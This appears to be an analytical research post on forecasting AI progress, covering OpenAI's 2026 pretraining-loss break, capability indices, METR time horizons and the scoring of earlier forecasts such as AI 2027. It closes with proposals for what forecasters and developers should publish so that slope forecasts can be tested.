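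The evidence for 2026 is less clear. METR dates the loss break to February. OpenAI's best score on the public ECI rose by 14.6 points between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the same pace as the whole public frontier since September 2024, so OpenAI's benchmark slope had not yet changed two months after the loss break. This is what one would expect if loss trends change before benchmark trends.

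However, GPT-5.5's loss was only about as low as that of GPT-4.5, released 14 months earlier, so there was little reason for benchmark scores to accelerate by April. GPT-5.5 Pro still scored at least 23 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the public index, mostly through improvements that loss does not capture. The later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, are a better test because their loss is much lower. If that difference mattered as much as the earlier examples suggest, OpenAI's scores should have started to rise by clearly more than 14 points a year. OpenAI published an ECI series for its own models in *Research acceleration* (2026), four days before the loss data came out. The most direct test would be to compare each model's ECI score with its loss.

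Comparing one company's benchmark scores with another's loss can give the wrong order of events. Anthropic's AECI slope rose from about October 2025, four months before OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. But OpenAI's pretraining could not have caused Anthropic's gains, so this doesn't show that benchmark scores lead loss. A better test would compare Anthropic's AECI with its own loss curve and estimate a break date for each. If pretraining drove the acceleration, Anthropic's loss should have started to fall faster by October 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI, its loss trend need not have changed.

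A developer knows a base model's loss before reinforcement learning and safety testing begin, so it can see a change in loss some months before the public sees the model. It may know even earlier if a scaling law predicts the loss, as OpenAI's did for GPT-4. Outsiders had no such advance notice in 2026, because GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale when OpenAI published its loss series, nine months after the break that METR found. By then, outsiders could test the model itself to see whether progress had sped up.

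### What should happen between 0.68 and 0.70

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. None of the loss values OpenAI has published reaches that range. His forecast is therefore bolder than the loss threshold Du and colleagues found for exam questions, which they located only after models had crossed it.

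The claim doesn't include a date, and the implied date depends heavily on which slope continues. The next table starts from a loss of 0.76 in November 2026. The middle row again uses an assumed floor of 0.5 and exponent of 0.15.

| Pace after November 2026 | Loss reaches 0.70 | Loss reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's later slope, 0.156 a year | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| Fivefold compute growth a year, same methods | December 2027 | May 2028 |
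| METR's earlier slope, 0.022 a year | August 2029 | July 2030 |

All of these dates should be earlier if OpenAI's internal model is already well below 0.76. They vary because the reason the loss fell in 2026 is unknown. The window should come by the middle of 2027 if AI help sustains the steep slope, and at least several months later if gw's explanation is right.

A larger problem with the claim is that "transformative capabilities" could mean almost anything. A forecaster would have to name tasks and a minimum score before a model enters the window. The comparison with mathematics does not solve this, since Pachocki matched the results to a loss of 0.76 after they had happened. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

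Testing the claim also requires a baseline, because models will probably improve on the way to 0.70 even if nothing special happens there. The obvious baseline, the past relation between loss and capability, is too unstable to extrapolate far. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, AECI rose by 10 points as loss fell by 0.028 nats. Applying the same rate from o3's score of 149 down to a loss of 0.76 gives a score of about 200, but Anthropic reported only 186.3 for its strongest unreleased model in December 2026. Either a given fall in loss now raises AECI by less than it used to, or GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o did not come from lower loss alone.

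Finally, the forecast has to state what happens after pretraining. Models with a loss of about 0.90 span 22 points of AECI, depending mainly on their reinforcement learning. If a new model at 0.69 does something remarkable, the cause could therefore be its lower loss or a better method in the later stages. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to apply the same later training to base models with losses above and inside the window, then compare the results. It could also publish its base models' scores on the chosen tasks before any reinforcement learning, a control that requires less compute. A jump that begins only inside the window and also appears in those scores would be strong evidence for Pachocki's claim.

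## Forecasts of faster or slower progress, scored

Pachocki's forecast has no date, but the dates of several earlier forecasts of faster or slower progress have passed. Each can be scored on the direction, date and size of the change, and compared with a simple extension of the trend at the time. The method behind a correct forecast also matters, because other people can reuse a fitted curve, but to repeat a correct judgement about causes, such as reinforcement learning or AI help with research, they would need to know which causes to look for.

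### AI 2027 and its accelerating curve

The best-known forecast of acceleration is AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, and during 2027 they go from fully automating coding to superintelligence. Its timeline model let the time horizon grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

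Suppose the time horizon first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 40 months, so the time horizon would become infinite at that point. After one year, it would have grown about 10-fold, compared with 8-fold under steady four-month doublings. The first year of data can therefore hardly distinguish the two curves. After two years, it would have grown about 400-fold, compared with 64-fold.

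The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Progress on the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, was 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from the group's April 2025 model, progress was 1.04 times as fast.

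Readers noticed early that progress was falling short of the published curve. When tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replied that the curve showed four hours by the end of 2025. Public models did not reach three hours until April 2026.

The 1.04 is weak evidence of success, because a steady exponential would have done almost as well that year. In the second year, the same central path rises to about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) wrote in October 2026 that a forecast of 6 hours by year end still seemed on track. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses ECI scores to derive a much higher estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. Even if that doubled by the end of December,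 it would be less than half of the path's 120 hours.

The first year's score may also be too favorable because equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% time horizon was still in that easier range when GPT-5 came out.

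In August 2026, the group raised its overall grade to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. This does not show that progress had caught up, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) left out the expired benchmark predictions. One of these was a clear miss. AI 2027 had forecast a score of 85% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The February review had also calculated averages of 75% and 84% by weighting every prediction equally, before settling on the lower figure.

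### What the group's model missed

By then, the group relied less on time horizons, because forecasters disagreed strongly about how much the curve should steepen. It preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated uplift at 2 and assumed that the amount above 1 would double every five months. At that rate, uplift would reach 20 after 4.2 doublings, in about May 2028. With an uplift of 20, a company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date by extrapolating revenue and time horizons, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

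Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised the group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7-fold. (AI's 80% share of METR's estimated doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) That put the acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. Under even the most aggressive version of the group's August model, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%. The three extrapolations had agreed, but they shared a model, so their agreement did not rule out a mistake in it.

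The 2025 scenario therefore correctly predicted that automated research would speed up progress, and roughly when, but its time horizons were far too high. This success is provisional, because nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that reinforcement learning reached Anthropic late, would remove most of it if correct.

The group's forecasts also followed recent data in both directions. Its expected dates moved later during 2025, when progress fell behind the scenario. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and after METR's report every contributor expected AI to outperform human AI researchers sometime in 2027. Updating this way is sensible, but it gives little advance warning because the forecasts change only as the slope does.

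### Which slope to extend

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thought very fast progress was plausible that year. He thought developers might greatly expand reinforcement learning and get larger training runs to work, which could raise the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. The data also fitted a single jump when o3 came out, rather than a sustained speedup. Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress and forecast 170-day doublings for the next two years. His probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 fell from 25% to 15%.

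That correction went too far. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in early 2026, about six months after the date in the fast scenario. By March, Greenblatt had changed his mind again. He had expected slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts faster progress, because recent models had beaten his expectations and he expected a large increase in training compute. The result so far depends on the measure. Anthropic's internal pace roughly doubled, but the public ECI frontier kept its old slope until at least June, and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is about the same as Greenblatt's estimate for 2025.

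Ajeya Cotra also had to choose between slopes. On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, she forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and she added a few in case the faster recent trend was real. The recent trend, with doublings every 3.6 months, would have given about 60 hours, so on a logarithmic scale her forecast was only about a fifth of the way from the long-run trend to the recent one. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the forecast much too conservative, although METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5.3 to 66.

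| Forecast or estimate | Growth of the 50% time horizon per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025, main trend | 3.3-fold | Models since 2019 |
| METR, early 2025, tentative alternative | 5- to 16-fold | Six data points from 2024 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 4.4-fold | Average pace of the previous two years |
| Cotra, January 2026 | About 4-fold | Old trend, raised slightly |
| METR, November 2026, measured | 10-fold | Recent models |

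The most accurate number came from a simple fit. *METR Time Horizons* recounts that METR's original report noted a possible speedup in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but this was speculative with only six data points. Results from later models confirmed the speedup. Extending the fitted slope would have been more accurate than both later compromises. The fit measured a change that had already happened, and it could not have shown that the change would last, which is what Greenblatt and Cotra doubted.

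Slopes are also easier to score than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on METR's tasks. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could still bias the slope and has not been tested.

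### The pretraining wall

In November 2024, news outlets reported that larger pretraining runs at OpenAI and other companies had brought disappointing gains, and many commentators concluded that pretraining had hit a wall. They were largely right about OpenAI at the time, since its loss stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

The exception, GPT-4.5, also fits the reports. Under an ordinary scaling law, with the exponent and range of floors assumed earlier for OpenAI's code, its small gain over GPT-4o would require 1.4 to 1.9 times the compute. If GPT-4.5 used much more than that, it improved less than the scaling law predicts.

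The forecast that AI progress would hit a wall failed almost at once. Reasoning models had just appeared, and over the next two years the public ECI frontier rose more than twice as fast as models without reasoning had. The narrower forecast, that pretraining itself would stay flat, held through 2025 but failed in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall steeply. Raschka, who had said throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, takes the loss data as confirmation, but GPT-4.5 was the only new OpenAI model in 2025 whose loss clearly supported him.

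Outsiders could not tell whether larger runs had stopped working or companies had stopped completing them. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5, though it was very unsure. If gw is right that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up, the flat loss was evidence about the company's execution and only weak evidence about the scaling law.

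Greenblatt came closest to predicting the recovery. In a March 2026 post, he expected a large increase in training compute that year, probably mostly for pretraining, and considered especially fast pretraining progress possible. The loss data that confirmed his forecast came out eight months later. The forecast was slightly late, since METR dates the break to February, and he did not estimate how much the loss would change. He based it on a judgement about computing power and overdue training runs, whereas extending a straight line through OpenAI's losses up to the end of 2025 would have given a forecast of almost no improvement.

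### Running out of text

Forecasts that developers would run out of text are harder to score. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, training sets would match the whole stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That period has only just begun, and the estimate concerns the supply of text, so it is not by itself a forecast of slope.

The formula that Muennighoff's team fitted for repeated data can be used to forecast how the loss would change after new text ran out. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers split it evenly between model size and data, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. Under the formula, four passes over the same text cover about a year and a half of that growth almost as well as new text would. Sixteen passes cover nearly three years, but by then each extra pass adds much less. The loss would therefore flatten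 gradually, starting a year or more after the text ran out. It would flatten sooner if repetition can do harm, as in Chai and Xiong's results.

OpenAI's loss fell quickly in the first year of the window, so a shortage of text has not yet visibly slowed the decline. But OpenAI measures loss only on code and has not published how much text it uses or how often that text is repeated. A forecast of a slowdown for 2026 would have been wrong about OpenAI, and a forecast of one for 2030 cannot be scored yet.

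### Eighteen months of forecasts compared

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 comparison of a wider group found that superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

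| Question | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

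The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

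In March 2025, Todd argued that pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation at answering time and better agent software would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But he forecast slower progress than occurred. He was unsure whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one. He also treated a benchmark's rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain, when it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

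Forecasts in another survey were more accurate, over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress, who forecast scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd's forecast was lower, though he made it later and for a date a full year further on. The survey's forecasts were also nearly exact on open-ended machine-learning problems, but too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%) and too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).

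These forecasts were mainly of levels, and many forecasters knew o3's early scores, which already included much of the year's gain on some tests. They did worse on revenue, where the growth rate changed. Many seem to have assumed that AI companies' revenue would double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later, so a good one-year record is weak evidence that someone is right about the longer-term slope.

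Todd's ranking has a similar limitation because it covers a period when progress stayed on the faster of two candidate trends, which favours anyone inclined to optimism, whatever their reasons. One company forecast will soon provide another test. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

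### Shorter horizons inside companies

Ramez Naam objects that most of these scores measure the wrong thing. In November 2026, he compared benchmark-based time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, time horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The time horizon of the best model from any company in September was 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or AI 2027 implied.

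A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not affect the slope. If performance on real work always lagged by a factor of 33, it would reach each level about 18 months after the benchmarks at the current pace, but it would improve just as fast. Benchmark trends would overstate the speed of progress only if the gap widened.

Critics have replied to Naam that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the data, and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% time horizon. GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 5.5 times its 80% one. Suppose a model has the same ratio and 19% of its tasks are impossible at any length, perhaps because the instructions leave out something essential. To complete 80% of all the tasks, it has to complete nearly 99% of the possible ones, and under METR's equation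 those must be about 40 times shorter than if every task were possible. If 15% were impossible, they would need to be only 5.5 times shorter. In either case, the 50% time horizon would shrink by less than a factor of two.

This could reconcile Naam's figures with Greenblatt's much smaller estimate. In March 2026, Greenblatt put the gap between METR's tasks and randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at a factor of 2 or 3, and thought it was not growing quickly. He was mainly discussing 50% success. Comparing the internal and benchmark figures at that level would show how much of the 33-fold gap comes from impossible tasks.

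Impossible tasks cannot explain why the gap widened, however, because a fixed share of them shortens the time horizon by the same factor each time. Staff may have given harder work to better models, which would hide some of the improvement. But Redwood Research also reports that models' judgement improves substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents, and that poor judgement often holds them back on loosely specified work. Naam's claim of a shallower slope on such work is therefore plausible, but four months of data from one company cannot establish it.

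### Which forecasts get graded

Most forecasts of AI progress are never scored. The annual State of AI Report is an exception, and graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Greenblatt, Cotra, Todd and the AI 2027 team also chose to review their own forecasts, which they could do because they had published numbers. Someone who announced a pretraining wall without a date or a measure never has to revisit the claim. The scored record therefore over-represents careful forecasters, many of whom read one another's work and may share errors.

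How accurate a forecast looks also depends on the date of the review. In August 2025, Greenblatt's eight-hour scenario looked like a clear overestimate. Six months later, it seemed to have the right cause but a date half a year too early. By October 2026, the common complaint was that nearly everyone had predicted progress that was too slow.

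## What forecasters and developers must publish for a slope forecast to be tested

Forecasters can avoid arguments about when to grade a forecast by naming the date in advance. The date should depend on how long a change of slope takes to show up in ordinary data. A useful forecast has to come before the change shows up, since anyone can see a break once enough later models have come out.

### How long a break takes to confirm

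Suppose a capability index has been rising by 8 points a year and then starts rising by 15, close to the 2024 change that Epoch AI estimated with a hinge fit. One new model comes out each quarter, and scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The new trend is 1.75 points above the old one at the first model after the break, 3.5 at the second and 7 at the fourth.

If t is the time in years from the break to each model, the standard error of the estimated slope change is 3/√(Σt²). For two models, Σt² is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125, so the standard error is 5.4 points a year and the true change of 7 is only 1.3 standard errors. For four models, Σt² is 1.875, and the change is 3.2 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least two standard errors, so an observer could report the break with some confidence after nine to twelve months. A forecast published on the day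 of the break would come nine to twelve months before the observer's report, but it would add nothing if it were published a year later.

This is the best case, because it assumes that the observer knows the old trend exactly, knows the date of the break, and can rule out a one-time jump. The table shows how many standard errors the same slope change amounts to when the observer must estimate the old trend from eight earlier models or allow for a jump.

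| Models since the break | Best case | Old trend estimated from eight models | Jump also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

Estimating the old trend is the larger problem. With eight earlier models, the observer needs about ten new ones, or two and a half years, to pass three standard errors.

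Jumps matter because they show up as slope changes in the simple test. Suppose the index rises by 5 points at once, about as much as it did with the first reasoning models, and then keeps rising at 8 points a year. After four models, the test would show a slope change of 3.0 standard errors, almost the same as for a real slope change.

An observer who doesn't know the date of the break will try several dates and keep the one that fits best. If the tests were independent, trying ten dates would give a 37% chance that at least one result exceeds two standard errors, even with no break. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but the observer still needs a stricter threshold.

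Counting models that share a pretrained base as independent would also overstate the evidence. On METR's Anthropic chart, dprkay noticed that two unreleased models each have the same date as a public one, and inferred that each pair comes from a single pretrained model. The scores within a pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

The scatter may be smaller than 3 points. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which implies a measurement error with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and o3's interval is less than half as wide. Models also depart from the trend for reasons other than measurement error, so the total scatter is larger than these intervals alone imply. If it were 1.5 points, every figure in the table would double.

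A developer can test a slope measured against compute much faster, because the wait depends on the developer's budget and not on how often companies release models. In the earlier worked example, a drop in the exponent from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the loss by 0.06 nats after another tenfold increase in compute. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, one run at that scale would show a gap of 12 standard deviations, provided the developer had estimated the loss floor correctly.

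### What a forecaster has to publish

Every item in the next table closes off a way of turning a miss into a success after the outcome is known.

| What to publish | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|
| Data cut-off, version of the index and rule for including models | Adding, dropping or rescoring models until the trend bends |
| Curve family and rule for adding a break | Explaining any outcome with a more flexible curve |
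| Fitting method, with code | Mistaking a program's error for a finding |
| Assumed cause and training methods | Excusing a miss with a cause the forecast never mentioned |
| Direction of the break | Claiming success whichever way the slope moves |
| Place of the break, with an interval | Waiting indefinitely for the break to arrive |
| Size of the break, with an interval | Counting a trivial change as a success |
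| The no-break rival | Taking credit for progress the old trend already implied |
| Scoring rule | Choosing the measure on which the forecast did best |
| End date | Grading the forecast when it happens to look good |

The rule for which models to include affects the estimated change in slope. METR estimated a 1.9-fold increase, but when dprkay used only Anthropic's largest models, the result was a jump followed by a 1.63-fold increase. A forecast also has to say whose models it covers. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's slope changed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so a forecast that the slope would double in 2025 would have been right only for Anthropic.

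In its 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available on each day, and a line drawn between successive records. The last version keeps a company from appearing to progress faster just because it releases models more often. A forecaster could do the same, naming one version as the main test and the others as checks.

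The forecast should also name a fixed version of the index, because scores can change after a model's release. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, and now rescales scores on those tiers so that the highest possible result counts as 100%. A raw score of 30% becomes about 53%. If a model has taken both the original and the revised test, only the revised score counts. These corrections improve the index, but a forecaster who compares a new version with a prediction based on an old one could find a break caused by the corrections.

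Whether a forecast passes can depend on the rule for adding a break, even when the data stay the same. Epoch AI estimated the 2024 increase in slope at 1.9-fold with a hinge fit and at 2.3-fold with separate lines for reasoning and other models. A forecast that the slope would at least double would fail under the hinge fit and pass under the separate lines.

A forecaster can use a fixed rule to decide whether to add a break to a trend line. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion for its piecewise line, which adds a penalty of ln n for each constant in a curve fitted to n data points. Adding one break to a straight line adds two constants, the date of the break and the change in slope. To be worth adding under this criterion, the break has to reduce the sum of squared errors by at least 28% with 17 data points, or 41% with eight.

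If Hoffmann's team had published its code, readers might have found that the fitting program stopped too early. The team explained this only after Besiroglu's team had shown that the published constants fitted badly.

A scoring rule should be proper, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Fithian used several proper rules to compare ways of estimating time horizons on results left out of the fit. The forecaster also has to choose how far ahead to score. Epoch AI calculated errors over five ranges, from the next model to a full year. It had chosen the six-month range in advance, which prevented it from reporting whichever range favoured a particular curve.

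### What a developer has to publish

Even a perfect forecast cannot be scored without results to compare it with, and most of the results that matter are inside companies.

| What to publish | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every run in the scaling study, not only the best | Selection can create or hide a bend |
| Parameters, unique and repeated tokens, and compute for each run | Different counting rules give different slopes |
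| The settings tried at each scale | Poorly tuned small runs imitate a plateau |
| Repeat runs with different random seeds | Noise looks like a break |
| Loss on a fixed test set with a fixed tokeniser | A changed ruler looks like a changed model |
| Training dates as well as release dates | A delayed launch looks like slow research |
| Pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute, separately | The wrong stage of training gets the credit |
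| The result on each test question, with the inference budget | Nobody can check the scale or compare models fairly |

The inference budget is how much computation a model may use when it answers, which evaluators usually set as a limit on tokens.

Publishing every run lets outsiders estimate how well a developer tuned its models. Lourie and colleagues use a statistical model of how losses vary across randomly chosen settings near the best ones. Outsiders can fit it to all the runs, though not to the best run alone, to estimate the lowest loss that better tuning could reach and how hard that loss is to find. They could then check whether a suspected plateau came from poor settings at the small end of the curve.

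Seeds are the random choices that a training run starts from, such as the initial values of the parameters. If the losses of runs that differ only in their seeds have a standard deviation of 0.005 nats, the average of four runs has a standard error of 0.0025 nats. Repeating the largest run is usually too expensive, but repeats at smaller scales would at least show how large an ordinary forecast miss is. Patel and Han ran several seeds because the benchmark scores they used were noisier than loss.

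A fixed tokeniser is hard to keep for years, and OpenAI changed its own between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Reporting loss per byte of text solves most of the problem:

bits per byte = (loss per token in nats) / (0.693 × average bytes per token)

A loss of 0.900 nats per token is 0.325 bits per byte if tokens average 4 bytes. If a new tokeniser's tokens average 4.2 bytes, a model that predicts the same text equally well has a loss of 0.945 nats per token but still 0.325 bits per byte.

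The test set has to stay private, or its text may end up in the training data of later models. It also becomes outdated, because programmers change their habits and new models learn the new habits. A developer could keep the old set and add a new one each year, testing the old base models on both. If the slope changes on the old set but not on the new one, the old set is the likely cause.

Training dates would help to settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's loss in 2026. If gw is right that two years of delayed improvements arrived together, there should have been long gaps between large training runs, then several runs in quick succession. Release dates show only when OpenAI sold the results. Readers could check for the gaps if OpenAI published the start and end dates of each pretraining run and identified which products share a base model.

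Separate figures for reinforcement learning would become more important if developers adopted Pachocki's proposal. Kaplan describes it as a series of shared limits, based on loss and other measures, that a company would not cross until it reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more from reinforcement learning instead. Loss would then flatten because of the limit while capability kept rising, and a forecaster who saw only the loss would mistake this for a change in the scaling law.

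The inference budget may explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026 but public capability indices, including the ECI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note from 5 December 2026. The note suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures a single prediction, whereas a benchmark may let a model write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model with a much lower loss could therefore lead by little on a benchmark if it gained less from the extra tokens. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Testing the hypothesis would require each model's scores at several token limits.

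Results on individual questions let outsiders check the scale. Fithian could re-estimate the difficulty of METR's tasks only because task-by-task results existed for 26 AI systems. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would lengthen METR's time horizons by 28 to 47%, and has also asked METR for the data needed to test whether the people it timed on harder tasks were more skilled.

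Sometimes even the overall scores are hard to obtain. Anthropic published its AECI results as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to extract the numbers from the image. A table would have prevented errors in reading the plot without revealing any more information.

### One complete forecast

gw's account of OpenAI's loss can serve as a model, because it implies that the steep fall in 2026 will slow once the backlog is used up. The forecast below starts from a loss of 0.76, with the floor of 0.5 and exponent of 0.15 assumed earlier. Its numbers illustrate the form and are only as good as those assumptions.

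| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration date | 5 December 2026 |
| Quantity | Fall in loss on OpenAI's held-out code, from GPT-6.2 Astra's base model to the best base model OpenAI has released by the end date |
| Data cut-off | The series OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, with every released model included |
| Curve and break rule | METR's hinge, extended by one new break and no others |
| Fitting method | Old slope from METR's fit; new slope calculated from the floor, the exponent and fivefold yearly compute growth, plus 0.01 for better methods |
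| Assumed cause | OpenAI has used up its backlog of pretraining improvements |
| Direction | Flatter |
| Place | Mid-January 2027 (80% interval: December 2026 to mid-April 2027) |
| Size | From 0.156 to 0.07 nats a year (80% interval for the new slope: 0.045 to 0.095) |
| Predicted fall | 0.08 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.023 |
| No-break rival | METR's slope continues, for a fall of 0.156 nats with the same standard deviation |
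| Scoring rule | Ratio of the probability densities that the forecast and the rival give to the result, assuming normal distributions |
| Verdict | Success from 0.04 to 0.10; failure at 0.135 or more; undecided in between; below 0.04, right direction but wrong size |
| End date | 1 December 2027 |
| Void if | OpenAI stops publishing the series, releases no new base model, or changes the test without retesting GPT-6.2 Astra |

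The predicted fall is the sum of about 0.02 nats from six weeks at the old slope and 0.06 nats from ten and a half months at the new one. The standard deviation allows for uncertainty about the date, the slope and the timing of releases.

The verdicts follow from the scoring rule. A fall of 0.10 is about 13 times as likely under the forecast as under the rival, while a fall of 0.135 is about 11 times as likely under the rival as under the forecast. A fall of 0.118 is equally likely under both. The lower limit of 0.04 is needed because the likelihood ratio alone would also favour the forecast if OpenAI's progress stopped completely, which the forecast doesn't predict.

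Writing the forecast out shows that its weakest assumption is the floor. A fall of 0.156 nats in one year would require about 450 times the effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) if the floor is 0.5, but only about 16 times if it is 0.3. With the lower floor, if training compute grew fivefold, efficiency would have to improve about threefold, which is much easier to imagine. A forecaster who believed in the lower floor should therefore predict a larger fall and assign the rival a higher probability.

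The entry for data also matters because OpenAI's unreleased internal model already had a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra when the company published the series. If the gap was, say, 0.08 nats, releasing that model would by itself produce the entire drop in loss forecast for the year, and any further progress would move the result towards the rival forecast. The forecaster has to read the gap from OpenAI's chart and adjust the prediction before registering it.

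A fall of 0.15 would refute the forecast, but it could come from AI help with research or from much more compute than the forecaster assumed. Outsiders would need to know how much compute each run used to tell which caused it.

### What researchers and companies publish now

Academic papers on scaling laws often omit what other researchers would need to repeat the fit. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 of them:

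| What the paper includes | Papers out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| Description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
| Description of how the models were evaluated | 29 |
| Description of how the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Only a third of the papers provide the measurements or models someone else would need to redo the fit. Fifteen don't explain their method for counting parameters or compute, and the counting method was the main source of the false slope in Kaplan's 2020 study.

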